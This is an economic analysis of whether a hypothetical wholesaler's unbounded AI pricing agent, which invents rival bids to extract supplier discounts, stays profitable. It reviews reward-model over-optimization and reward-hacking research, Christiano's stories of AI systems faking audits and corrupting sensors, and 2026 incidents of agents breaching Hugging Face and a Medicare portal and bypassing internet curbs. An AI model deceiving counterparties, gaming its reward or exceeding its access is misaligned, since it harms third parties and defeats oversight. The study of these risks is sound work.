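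Ostrand's lead is different because it rents AI models that its rivals can rent too. Those rivals could also remove the bounds on their agents within days. Ostrand's advantage therefore lasts only as long as they keep to the norm, unless it can turn the advantage into something they can't copy. A regulator should be careful about taking comfort from this. If the advantage disappears because suppliers have learned to check claims about rival bids, then defection was self-limiting. But the advantage could also disappear because every wholesaler has removed the bounds, which would spread the harm to the whole trade.

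### From more output to more profit

AI can greatly increase how much work a company does without increasing what it sells by as much. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent. Software releases rose by only 30 percent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Other things besides writing code were evidently also holding back releases.

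There is a similar gap inside Anthropic. Employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The productivity figure comes from interviews and informal polls, and people are not good at judging their own productivity. Even if the employees were right about their own tasks, running experiments and deciding what to try next also take time, so a large gain in one part of the work may speed up the whole much less.

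McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 percent a year before. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This doesn't prove that agents added nothing, because profits could have grown at the companies that already reported an effect. But it does make it unwise to assume that doubling the work a company's agents do will double its earnings.

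Ostrand is partly an exception. When an agent gets a supplier to cut its price by 5 percent, the saving adds directly to profit, without Ostrand having to build a product or find a customer. Price negotiation is therefore one of the tasks where an aggressive agent could raise profit fastest, and coding studies may understate the first year's gain. Those studies are more relevant to later growth, because Ostrand can get the same 5 percent cut only once and must find other savings to keep increasing its lead.

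### Banked gains and fading gains

If Ostrand put the bounds back tomorrow, it would keep whatever cash it had not already spent or promised to someone. Revenue can differ greatly from cash in hand, as two AI developers show. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter when its revenue reached $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic lost only $567 million on its operations that quarter, but it has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, and many of those agreements are non-cancelable or require payment regardless of use, as Daily Sabah reports. Such commitments may help a company grow, but they leave it with less money to pay a fine.

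A headline loss can overstate how much cash a company has lost. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72.4 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Kahawatungu, and no cash left the company. A deployer's cash flow and contracts are better evidence of the gains it has secured.

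Customers are harder to classify. Anthropic's prospectus gives some of the strongest evidence that they stay. The number paying it at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Its net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year before. But most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for each use, and they can send the next job to another model if their systems allow it. The retention figure also comes from a boom, when customers wanted more AI and might have spent more with Anthropic even if leaving was easy.

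OpenAI's history suggests that many customers could leave. It had the best-known chatbot and, with GPT-4, the longest technical lead on record when Anthropic's yearly revenue was $41 million. By 2026, Anthropic was earning more. OpenAI then regained ground partly through aggressive price cuts, according to The Straits Times, and price cuts would do little if customers were locked in. Competition may be even stronger among the cheapest models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes a new Meta model for repetitive agent tasks that costs 10 cents per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Still, OpenAI seems to have kept some benefit from its head start, since about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. First-mover advantage seems to have been real but much weaker than a permanent hold on the market, which fits the doubts that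 Askell and colleagues raised about it.

Ostrand's customers are shops, which will probably stay as long as its prices are lower. If Ostrand needs the unbounded agent to keep prices low, it will lose some shops when the bounds return. The gain from a shop will last at least three years if the shop has signed a three-year contract or its old wholesaler has closed.

Data also falls somewhere in between. Ostrand has learned through its agent the lowest price each supplier will accept, and it will still have that information after putting the bounds back. The information will help in next year's negotiations but will become less useful as costs change and contracts expire. An AI developer's records of how customers use its agents may stay useful longer, because the developer can train new models on them. Nobody knows how much longer, and a claim that data gives a company a lasting advantage needs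 evidence that its rivals can't collect or buy data nearly as good.

Epoch AI's figures show that a research lead normally fades within months, but a company can slow this by keeping its methods secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster, according to a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He presented the roadmap risk as a safety concern, which it may well be, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead. Secrecy would matter most if automated research could make a lead permanent.

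### Assumptions for Ostrand

None of these sources isolates the growth that comes from aggressive deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic differ in their products, prices and funding, any of which could explain a difference in their growth. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, not what a company gains by controlling it loosely. In the coffee-trade simulation by Sugiura and colleagues, the model that refused sham trades earned about as much as the one that proposed them, so the gain from aggressive deployment may be zero in some markets.

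A company could measure its own early gain with an experiment like METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot covered one task and measured the benefit of a better model, not of looser controls. But Ostrand could use the same method to assign each negotiation at random to a bounded or an unbounded agent and compare the prices they get. It should do this in a simulation, because an unbounded agent might cheat real suppliers. The simulation would measure the first gain, but not how rivals and suppliers would respond over several years.

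Without such evidence, we have to assume a figure for Ostrand's excess growth. Suppose Ostrand would have made a gross profit of $5 billion a year with a bounded agent. (Gross profit is what the shops pay Ostrand minus what it pays the manufacturers.) With the unbounded agent, it made $6 billion in the first year, or 20 percent more. To keep the growth of the whole trade out of the comparison, suppose also that its rivals' gross profits stay flat.

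In the low case, the extra profit halves every year as suppliers become warier and Ostrand's better terms expire. In the middle case, Ostrand keeps its first-year advantage of 20 percent but never adds to it. In the high case, it uses its gains to pull ahead by another 20 percent every year. All three are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range, not forecasts. As before, the money Ostrand keeps earns 15 percent a year and the chance of paying a fine is 30 percent.

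| Assumption | Extra gross profit in years 1 to 4 | Total with returns by the end of year 4 | Break-even fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: the advantage halves each year | $1.0, $0.5, $0.25 and $0.125 billion | $3.0 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Middle: the advantage stays at 20 percent | $1.0 billion each year | $5.7 billion | $19 billion |
| High: 20 percent excess growth each year | $1.0, $2.2, $3.6 and $5.4 billion | $16.1 billion | $54 billion |

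The three cases look identical in the first year, when Ostrand has made $1 billion and nobody has complained. In the second year, the extra profit is $0.5 billion, $1 billion or $2.2 billion. A board or regulator with access to the accounts could begin to tell the cases apart after two years, if it can also estimate what the bounded agent would have earned. Defection is self-reinforcing only in the high case, which requires Ostrand to find a new advantage every year that its rivals can't match without breaking the norm themselves.

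## Estimating when over-optimization starts to cost the deployer

In all three cases for Ostrand, the unbounded agent still earns more in year four than a bounded one would have, but this may overstate its advantage. The agent pursues the quarterly profit recorded in Ostrand's accounts, while Ostrand's owners want profit that lasts. At first the same deals serve both aims. Later the agent may find deals that raise quarterly profit but hurt the company, such as a very low price from a supplier that is about to fail. If this over-optimization began early enough and cost Ostrand enough, the losses would limit defection without any court.

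### The proxy and the gold score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how training a language model to pursue a proxy for a real goal first improves and then worsens its results on that goal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like an answer. Its predictions are imperfect, so its score is only a proxy for what people want. Checking the proxy against real people would have required a very large number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true one, the "gold" score. They used this model to choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those choices to supply the proxy score.

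They then optimized a language model for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model so that its answers get higher proxy scores. In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One of their test questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten candidate answers, "a sponge" had the highest proxy score. Among a hundred, an answer about a tornado scored highest. Its proxy score was almost four times the sponge's, but its gold score was below zero. But single questions don't follow the average closely. Among 30,000 candidates, the answer with the highest proxy score was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

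Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by how far the model's answers had moved from those of the starting model. Their distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, these curves fitted the averages well:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

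Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how fast the damage builds up. Both depend on the reward model, and β was smaller for larger reward models. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

### Where the gain peaks and where it is gone

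The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero when log d = α/β, or d = e^(α/β). This is e (about 2.7) times the peak distance, and beyond it the model is worse than before optimization.

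These distances don't measure time. In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows very slowly as n rises. If the gold score peaked at 100 candidates, the gain would disappear at about 5 million. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A gain that peaked after 1,000 steps would then be gone after about 2,700. The two methods can't be compared by d either, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger distance to get the same gain.

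Ostrand's agent moves along the curve when Ostrand retrains it on the profits from past deals, or has it generate more possible offers and pick the most profitable. Elapsed time is a poor measure of this movement, because a company might run thousands of training steps in a week and then none for a year. An insurer who wants to know when the trouble will start should therefore ask how often Ostrand retrains the agent, how many offers the agent compares and what score it uses.

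Fresh feedback can move the peak. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a developer trained a new reward model k times during optimization, and α and β stayed the same, the gain at distance d would rise by βd log k. Recalculating the slope puts the peak k times as far out and k times as high. A developer who collected fresh feedback four times could then optimize four times as far before doing harm. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and they expect it to fail once k is large enough.

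Gao and colleagues point out that even human ratings can differ from what people actually want. The experiment doesn't capture this important kind of failure, because its gold score came from a model. They also thought their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might break down for models that are.

### How soon the peak comes

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under best-of-n sampling and some related methods, the true score has at most one turning point as optimization increases. Depending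 on how the proxy relates to the true score, it can also rise throughout or fall from the start. A regulator therefore can't assume that optimizing an agent further will eventually hurt its deployer.

More feedback data helps, but not much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 percent. Even if Ostrand's records of past deals are enormous, they won't let it safely optimize much further.

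In training runs where the proxy has a loophole, real performance can peak quickly. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests that a program could trick in three ways. The pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 86 percent. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then fell to 12 percent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account by practitioners, describes a similar split in an AI agent they were training. The agent's accuracy on questions held back from training fell from 26.8 percent at step 500 to 19.9 percent at step 1,000, while its training score rose. The account dates the split to step 1,302, which doesn't fit those figures, so the timing is rough.

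The onset also varies from model to model. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), most of the small models learned to exploit the proxy within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but Llama3.1-8B never did, even after training on examples of cheating. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Deng, Huang and colleagues delayed the exploitation by restricting the directions in which training could change the model. A deployer can therefore influence when its agent passes the peak, but can't look up a general figure for it.

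Over-optimization that appears early is fairly good news for a company, because a developer who still has a trustworthy score can see that score diverge from the one being optimized, return to an earlier version of the model, and lose only a few days' work. The danger is greater when nobody can see the divergence.

### Christiano's failure stories

Two essays by the AI researcher Paul Christiano describe how correcting the visible failures could lead to that danger. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), companies and governments hand over factories, investment and defense to AI systems, and the first failures are obvious. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupting the signals from it so that everything looks fine.

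People fix each of these failures by improving the score. The adviser now loses reward if a fraud comes to light later, corrected audits replace the false ones, and people check on the city by satellite. The fixes work, and people grow richer, but the fixes cover only what somebody can eventually detect. As the economy becomes too complicated for people to follow, they rely on AI systems to say whether anything is wrong, and those systems have learned to make sure nobody reports a problem. In the final failure, machines take over the sensors, and no report shows the takeover.

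The earlier essay, *What failure looks like*, adds the political point that people may not pay for expensive safeguards until they have had a clear warning. If they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never have the medium-sized failure that would warn them.

A company could go through the same process on a small scale. Suppose Ostrand's agent overcharges shops and also invents rival bids when it negotiates with suppliers. The shops check their invoices and complain, so Ostrand adds a rule against overcharging. The suppliers can't see the rival bids and don't complain. After a year Ostrand has a clean complaints record, and its managers give the agent larger contracts to negotiate.

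Christiano did not present the 2021 story as his main forecast. He wrote that it made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he put it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He suspected that AI systems would commit widespread fraud much earlier than in the story. That would be worse for the victims, but the failures would be visible and deployers would start losing money sooner.

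The experiment by Beigi and colleagues tests part of the argument. After their model had learned to cheat, they blocked two of the three tricks in some of the runs. The model switched to whichever trick still worked, and that trick then made up 85 to 91 percent of its cheating. When they rewarded it for passing the complete tests instead, cheating fell from 40 percent of programs to 3 percent. After they restored the faulty tests, the model was cheating regularly again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

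This supports Christiano on one point, since partial fixes moved the cheating to the loophole that remained. It also shows why he could be wrong, because the correction worked very well as long as the researchers had the complete tests. By asking the model direct questions about sample programs, Beigi and colleagues could also tell that cheating was coming about 40 steps before it became regular. The dispute is over whether people will still have something like the complete tests when AI systems do work that people can't check. This experiment covered only three known tricks, so it can't settle that, and it didn't measure whether a clean record makes people trust a system more.

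Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical reason for pessimism. A designer can usually rule out a failure after finding it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They prove that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal will then do worse than one that acts without any information, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of detail about what people want. The proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good most others are. Real preferences have more pattern than that, so the result probably overstates the problem. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with suitably limited capability can do better than the uninformed one, even with an imperfect goal, which supports using limited-ambition agents, as Ostrand's rivals do.

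### Who bears the cost

The curves predict a loss for the deployer only if the "true" score measures what the deployer wants. When Ostrand's agent invents a rival bid and gets a lower price, Ostrand gains at the supplier's expense. Ostrand's own curve has no peak unless the supplier finds out and retaliates. So we next need to estimate how much a company loses, apart from court-ordered payments, when people learn that it has harmed someone.

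*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) followed 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued for misleading accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The loss of reputation, meaning the future income that investors expected the company to lose through lower sales and higher contracting and borrowing costs, was more than 7.5 times the sum of all legal penalties. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus another $3.08: about $2.71 from damaged reputation and $0.36 from expected legal penalties.

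In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that polluters' share prices also fell, but by about as much as the legal penalties would cost them, leaving almost no loss from damaged reputation. The usual explanation is that misleading accounts hurt the investors and business partners a company needs, who then demand better terms or leave, while pollution mostly hurts outsiders who have no business with the company to withdraw.

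Reputational losses have an advantage over fines because the share price falls when the news comes out, perhaps years before a judgment. But they still depend on somebody discovering the misconduct. The ratio of 7.5 is high partly because the legal penalties were so small, so it can't simply be applied to a large fine on an AI company.

A proven lie about rival bids could cost Ostrand a great deal, because its suppliers could raise their opening prices, demand payment in advance or sell to someone else. A supplier that had already closed and its former workers could not respond in any of these ways.

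### Rollbacks and pauses

The clearest case of over-optimization that a deployer corrected quickly is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Tests before the launch had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers had felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead.

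This is a good example of self-limitation. OpenAI over-optimized a proxy measure, its customers noticed, and it withdrew the update within days. But the penalty was very small, because OpenAI lost only an update and some of its engineers' time, and went back to a version that people already liked. Flattery was also easy for users to see and post about, whereas a model that misled them more subtly might have kept its high ratings.

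The incidents of 2026 were more serious. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them, so this too looks like the pursuit of a proxy. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant for deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, reports that Anthropic responded similarly to problems of its own, halting outside cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

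OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI set no restart date and said it first needed to be confident in its new safeguards. A few days later, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits.

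Companies gave up training time and a finished model without a court order, and this loss is the best evidence that aggressive deployment can limit itself. How much they lost is harder to establish. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, two weeks without any progress would set OpenAI back about half a point, which is probably less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused at about the same time in August, so neither gained much on the other. Shelving the finished model was probably a bigger loss, but Hong's tests later in 2026 included a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the delay lasted a few months at most.

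The effect on sales is uncertain. OpenAI had a strong third quarter, which included the July attack and the August pause, and its growth stalled only after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The stall could have come from the lack of that product, competition from Anthropic, or OpenAI's own price cuts.

### What investors did

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. At the end of September, just after the second pause, The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI would probably not have sought a valuation 64 percent higher than in March if investors had seen the incidents as a serious threat to its profits.

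OpenAI raised less than it sought. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the first $11 billion had arrived by November 6 and that OpenAI had cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* later put the round at $15 billion. The valuation was 11 percent below what OpenAI had asked for but 47 percent above the March valuation.

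The reports give reasons other than the incidents for the missing $150 billion. Sostav's *OpenAI привлекла первые $11 млрд* says investors had become more cautious about AI companies in general and were worried about infrastructure costs and possible limits on building data centers in the United States. Expectations for Anthropic's stock market listing had also fallen, from $1.5 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, a drop of 13 to 20 percent, so OpenAI did no worse than its closest rival. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had paused some of its own training, and investors may have marked down both companies for the same kind of risk.

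OpenAI also postponed its listing. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as wanting to "get our feet under us" first. This could refer to the incidents or to the company's large losses.

The funding figures fit the environmental study better than the accounting study. The July attack harmed another company, while OpenAI's customers and investors suffered no obvious loss. But a valuation also reflects expected growth, so it could rise by 47 percent even if the incidents had cost tens of billions. The funding round rules out a ruinous reputational penalty, but it may not rule out a smaller one.

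### An estimate for Ostrand

How large the losses from Ostrand's unbounded agent must be to cancel its early gains depends heavily on when they start. Take the middle case, in which the agent earns an extra $1 billion a year and the money grows by 15 percent a year. Suppose that at some point Ostrand starts earning less each year than it would have with a bounded agent. The table shows how large that yearly loss must be to cancel the earlier gains by the end of year four.

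| First year of losses | Yearly loss that cancels the earlier gains |
|---|---|
| Year 2 | $0.44 billion |
| Year 3 | $1.3 billion |
| Year 4 | $4.0 billion |

A $4 billion loss would equal most of the $5 billion gross profit that Ostrand would normally make in a year. Its managers could avoid several years of losses by restoring the bounds when the first bad results came in, and they could keep most of what they had made. Over-optimization that starts late may therefore end the defection without making it unprofitable.

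Nobody has data on when a pricing agent would start to hurt its owner, so the Ostrand example also assumes that in year three some suppliers become suspicious and start to quote higher prices, which costs Ostrand $0.5 billion a year. In the middle case, its extra profit is $1 billion in each of the first two years and $0.5 billion in each of the next two. The total with returns falls from $5.7 billion to $4.5 billion, and the break-even fine falls from $19 billion to $15 billion. The unbounded agent still earns more than a bounded one would, so the managers have no financial reason to stop.

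## Estimating how long a failure goes unnoticed

Pressure to restore the bounds on Ostrand's agent would therefore have to come from outsiders, who can't act until they learn what the agent did.

This detection lag is easier to estimate in three parts: the time from the harmful act until the deployer discovers it, the time from that discovery until a victim or regulator learns of it, and the time from then until it becomes public. A deployer can stop a harm once it discovers it, but a lawsuit usually has to wait until a victim or regulator knows, so the relevant delay for a court penalty is the sum of the first two parts. Customers and investors can't react until the news is public.

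### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI developers admitted that agents in training or testing had entered other organizations' systems or put files online without permission. A dash means that only the total lag is known.

| Incident | Act | Deployer knew | Victim told | Public | Act to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 | July 21 | 10 days |
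| OpenAI agent enters Australian Medicare portal | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | 14 weeks |
| Anthropic's models breach three organizations in tests | From April | – | – | July 30 | 3 to 4 months |
| Google's Gemini test | May | – | – | September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI agents upload shared files | April | – | – | September 16 | About 5 months |
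| OpenAI model uploads a file to cite | October 2025 | – | – | September 16 | About 11 months |

The Hugging Face dates come from a technical report by OpenAI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the attack ended, and told Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had already announced on July 16 that somebody had attacked it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realized it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states instead that OpenAI claims to have become aware only after Hugging Face informed it. On either account, it helped that Hugging Face was watching its own systems closely.

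The lag also depends on whose knowledge counts. One team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission around May 26, eight weeks before the company contained this kind of behavior. Monitoring tools raised alerts on June 27 and July 5, but after the June alert, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

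The Medicare case shows all three parts of the lag. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorized access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from government emails and text messages. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find and record the breach, and another four to email the agency that runs the portal. The breach became public two weeks later. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected it.

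OpenAI was at fault for only part of the delay in the last two weeks. The company had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The agency took until September 15 to confirm the weakness and take the portal offline, and the prime minister's office heard on September 19. Meanwhile, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Victims can have their own reasons to keep a breach quiet, at least until they have fixed it.

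People who are told about a failure may also still not know what happened. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company's account of what the agent had retrieved included credentials. OpenAI apologized for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

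The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the two file uploads were among six cases OpenAI disclosed together. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as observed in the previous six months, although the earliest dates from October 2025. If both statements are exact, that case went unnoticed for at least four months.

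### Why the true lags are probably longer

The table includes only incidents that somebody found. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search billions of old training and test runs. Without the attack, the company might never have looked. An average of the known lags therefore leaves out every harm that is still hidden, probably including those that are hardest to find.

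The incidents also happened in training and testing, where developers have good reason to record what a model does. OpenAI could reconstruct in August what an agent had done in June. A wholesaler may keep its agent's emails, but nobody reads thousands of successful negotiations to check whether a rival bid existed. However, OpenAI claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. That may well be true of a break-in, but it's less reassuring about a lie to a supplier, which looks like ordinary business correspondence.

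A simple calculation shows how much the missing cases matter. Suppose that each month there is a constant chance h that somebody discovers a harm that is still hidden, and let L be the average number of months until discovery. One month has to pass in any case. After it, there is a chance of 1 − h that the harm is still hidden, and then the expected wait starts again from the beginning. So

L = 1 + (1 − h)L, which gives L = 1/h.

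If h is 5 percent, the average lag is 20 months. Half of the harms are noticed within 14 months, but a few go unnoticed for many years and raise the average.

Now suppose that a researcher counts only the harms discovered within w months of the act. Their average lag is

1/h − w(1 − h)^w / (1 − (1 − h)^w)

The table shows the result when the researcher stops after six months.

| Monthly chance of discovery | True average lag | Share discovered within six months | Average lag of those discovered |
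|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 months | 47 percent | 3.2 months |
| 5 percent | 20 months | 26 percent | 3.4 months |
| 2 percent | 50 months | 11 percent | 3.4 months |

The average in the last column hardly changes, even though the true lag is five times as long in the last row as in the first. A short study will find a lag of about three months whether discovery is fairly easy or very hard. Most of the known agent incidents happened between April and July 2026 and became public by September, so their lags of a few months are weak evidence of the true average. If somebody discovers another June 2026 breach in 2028, its lag will be about two years.

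An investigation can also cover too short a period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. An investigation limited to that week could not show how long the behavior had been going on.

The constant chance of discovery is a simplification. The chance may rise when one discovery starts a wider search, as it did at OpenAI, or fall as evidence disappears. If it falls far enough, some harms are never discovered, and an average lag for all harms no longer makes sense.

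### How long companies and employees hide misconduct

Concealed misconduct by people has been studied for longer than concealed misconduct by AI agents. Fraud by employees against their employer seems to come out fairly soon. *Occupational Fraud 2024*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 1,921 frauds, each the largest case that an investigator had recently completed. Half had lasted 12 months or less before detection, and 43 percent came to light through a tip. A constant 5.6 percent chance of detection each month would produce that median, with an average lag of about 18 months. But the survey includes only frauds that somebody found and investigated, so undetected cases are missing, as they are from the agent incidents.

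*How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, after the Enron scandal, its clients had to hire new auditors. The new auditors had a strong incentive to expose old frauds, because they would be blamed for leaving them in place. Dyck and colleagues assumed that fraud had been equally common among other large US companies, and compared how much of it came to light in each group. They concluded that about a third normally comes to light, the figure that Admati and colleagues cite. If the new auditors missed some frauds too, the true share is lower. The study supports a low chance of discovery, but it doesn't estimate how long discovery takes.

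Researchers have estimated the yearly chance of discovery for cartels, in which companies secretly agree on prices. *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) used the start and end dates of 184 price-fixing conspiracies that US authorities had prosecuted to estimate that the chance of getting caught in any one year was at most 13 to 17 percent. *Cartels: The Probability of Getting Caught in the European Union* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) applied a similar method to 86 European cartels and estimated the chance at about 13 percent.

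If the yearly chance of detection is a constant 13 to 17 percent, the average lag is about six to eight years. The real average for all cartels is probably longer, because both studies used only cartels that authorities had caught. Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg?*, tried to correct for this with a method that ecologists use to count wildlife. Ecologists catch some animals, release them, and use the number that turn up again in the next catch to estimate how many they have never caught. Ormosi applied the method to companies that European authorities had caught in cartels, sometimes more than once, and estimated that authorities discover less than a fifth of the companies involved.

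Data breaches usually come to light sooner, though the figures vary with the sample. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* surveyed 600 organizations that had suffered a breach and found that they took 181 days on average to identify it. *M-Trends 2025*, from the security firm Mandiant, gives a median of 11 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2024. The median was 26 days when an outsider reported the intrusion, but only five when the attackers revealed it themselves, typically to demand a ransom. The two reports disagree less than they seem to, partly because the few intrusions that last for years raise an average much more than a median.

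A profit-maximizing agent that takes a little from many people most resembles a cartel. Each of a cartel's buyers loses too little to justify an investigation and can't see what the price would otherwise have been. The companies that profit hold the evidence. By contrast, an employer can check its own books for theft, and a company that suspects a break-in can search its own network.

Any member of a cartel can confess, often in return for a lower fine, but Ostrand has no partner to expose it, which could make its conduct harder to discover. However, its agent puts its false claims in writing, and a supplier that doubts a rival bid can phone the rival. Some suppliers have lost enough to make the call worthwhile.

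### The deployer's reasons to stay silent

A deployer that discovers a harm before anyone else can decide how long the second part of the lag lasts, unless the law sets a deadline. Suppose Ostrand's managers find the false bids and expect to pay a fine F if they report them. If they say nothing, they will pay only if an outsider finds out. If the chance of discovery is one-third, then by Becker's arithmetic silence costs more on average than reporting only when the fine for a concealed harm is more than three times F. This comparison leaves out the extra $1 billion or so that Ostrand can earn each year if it also keeps the agent running.

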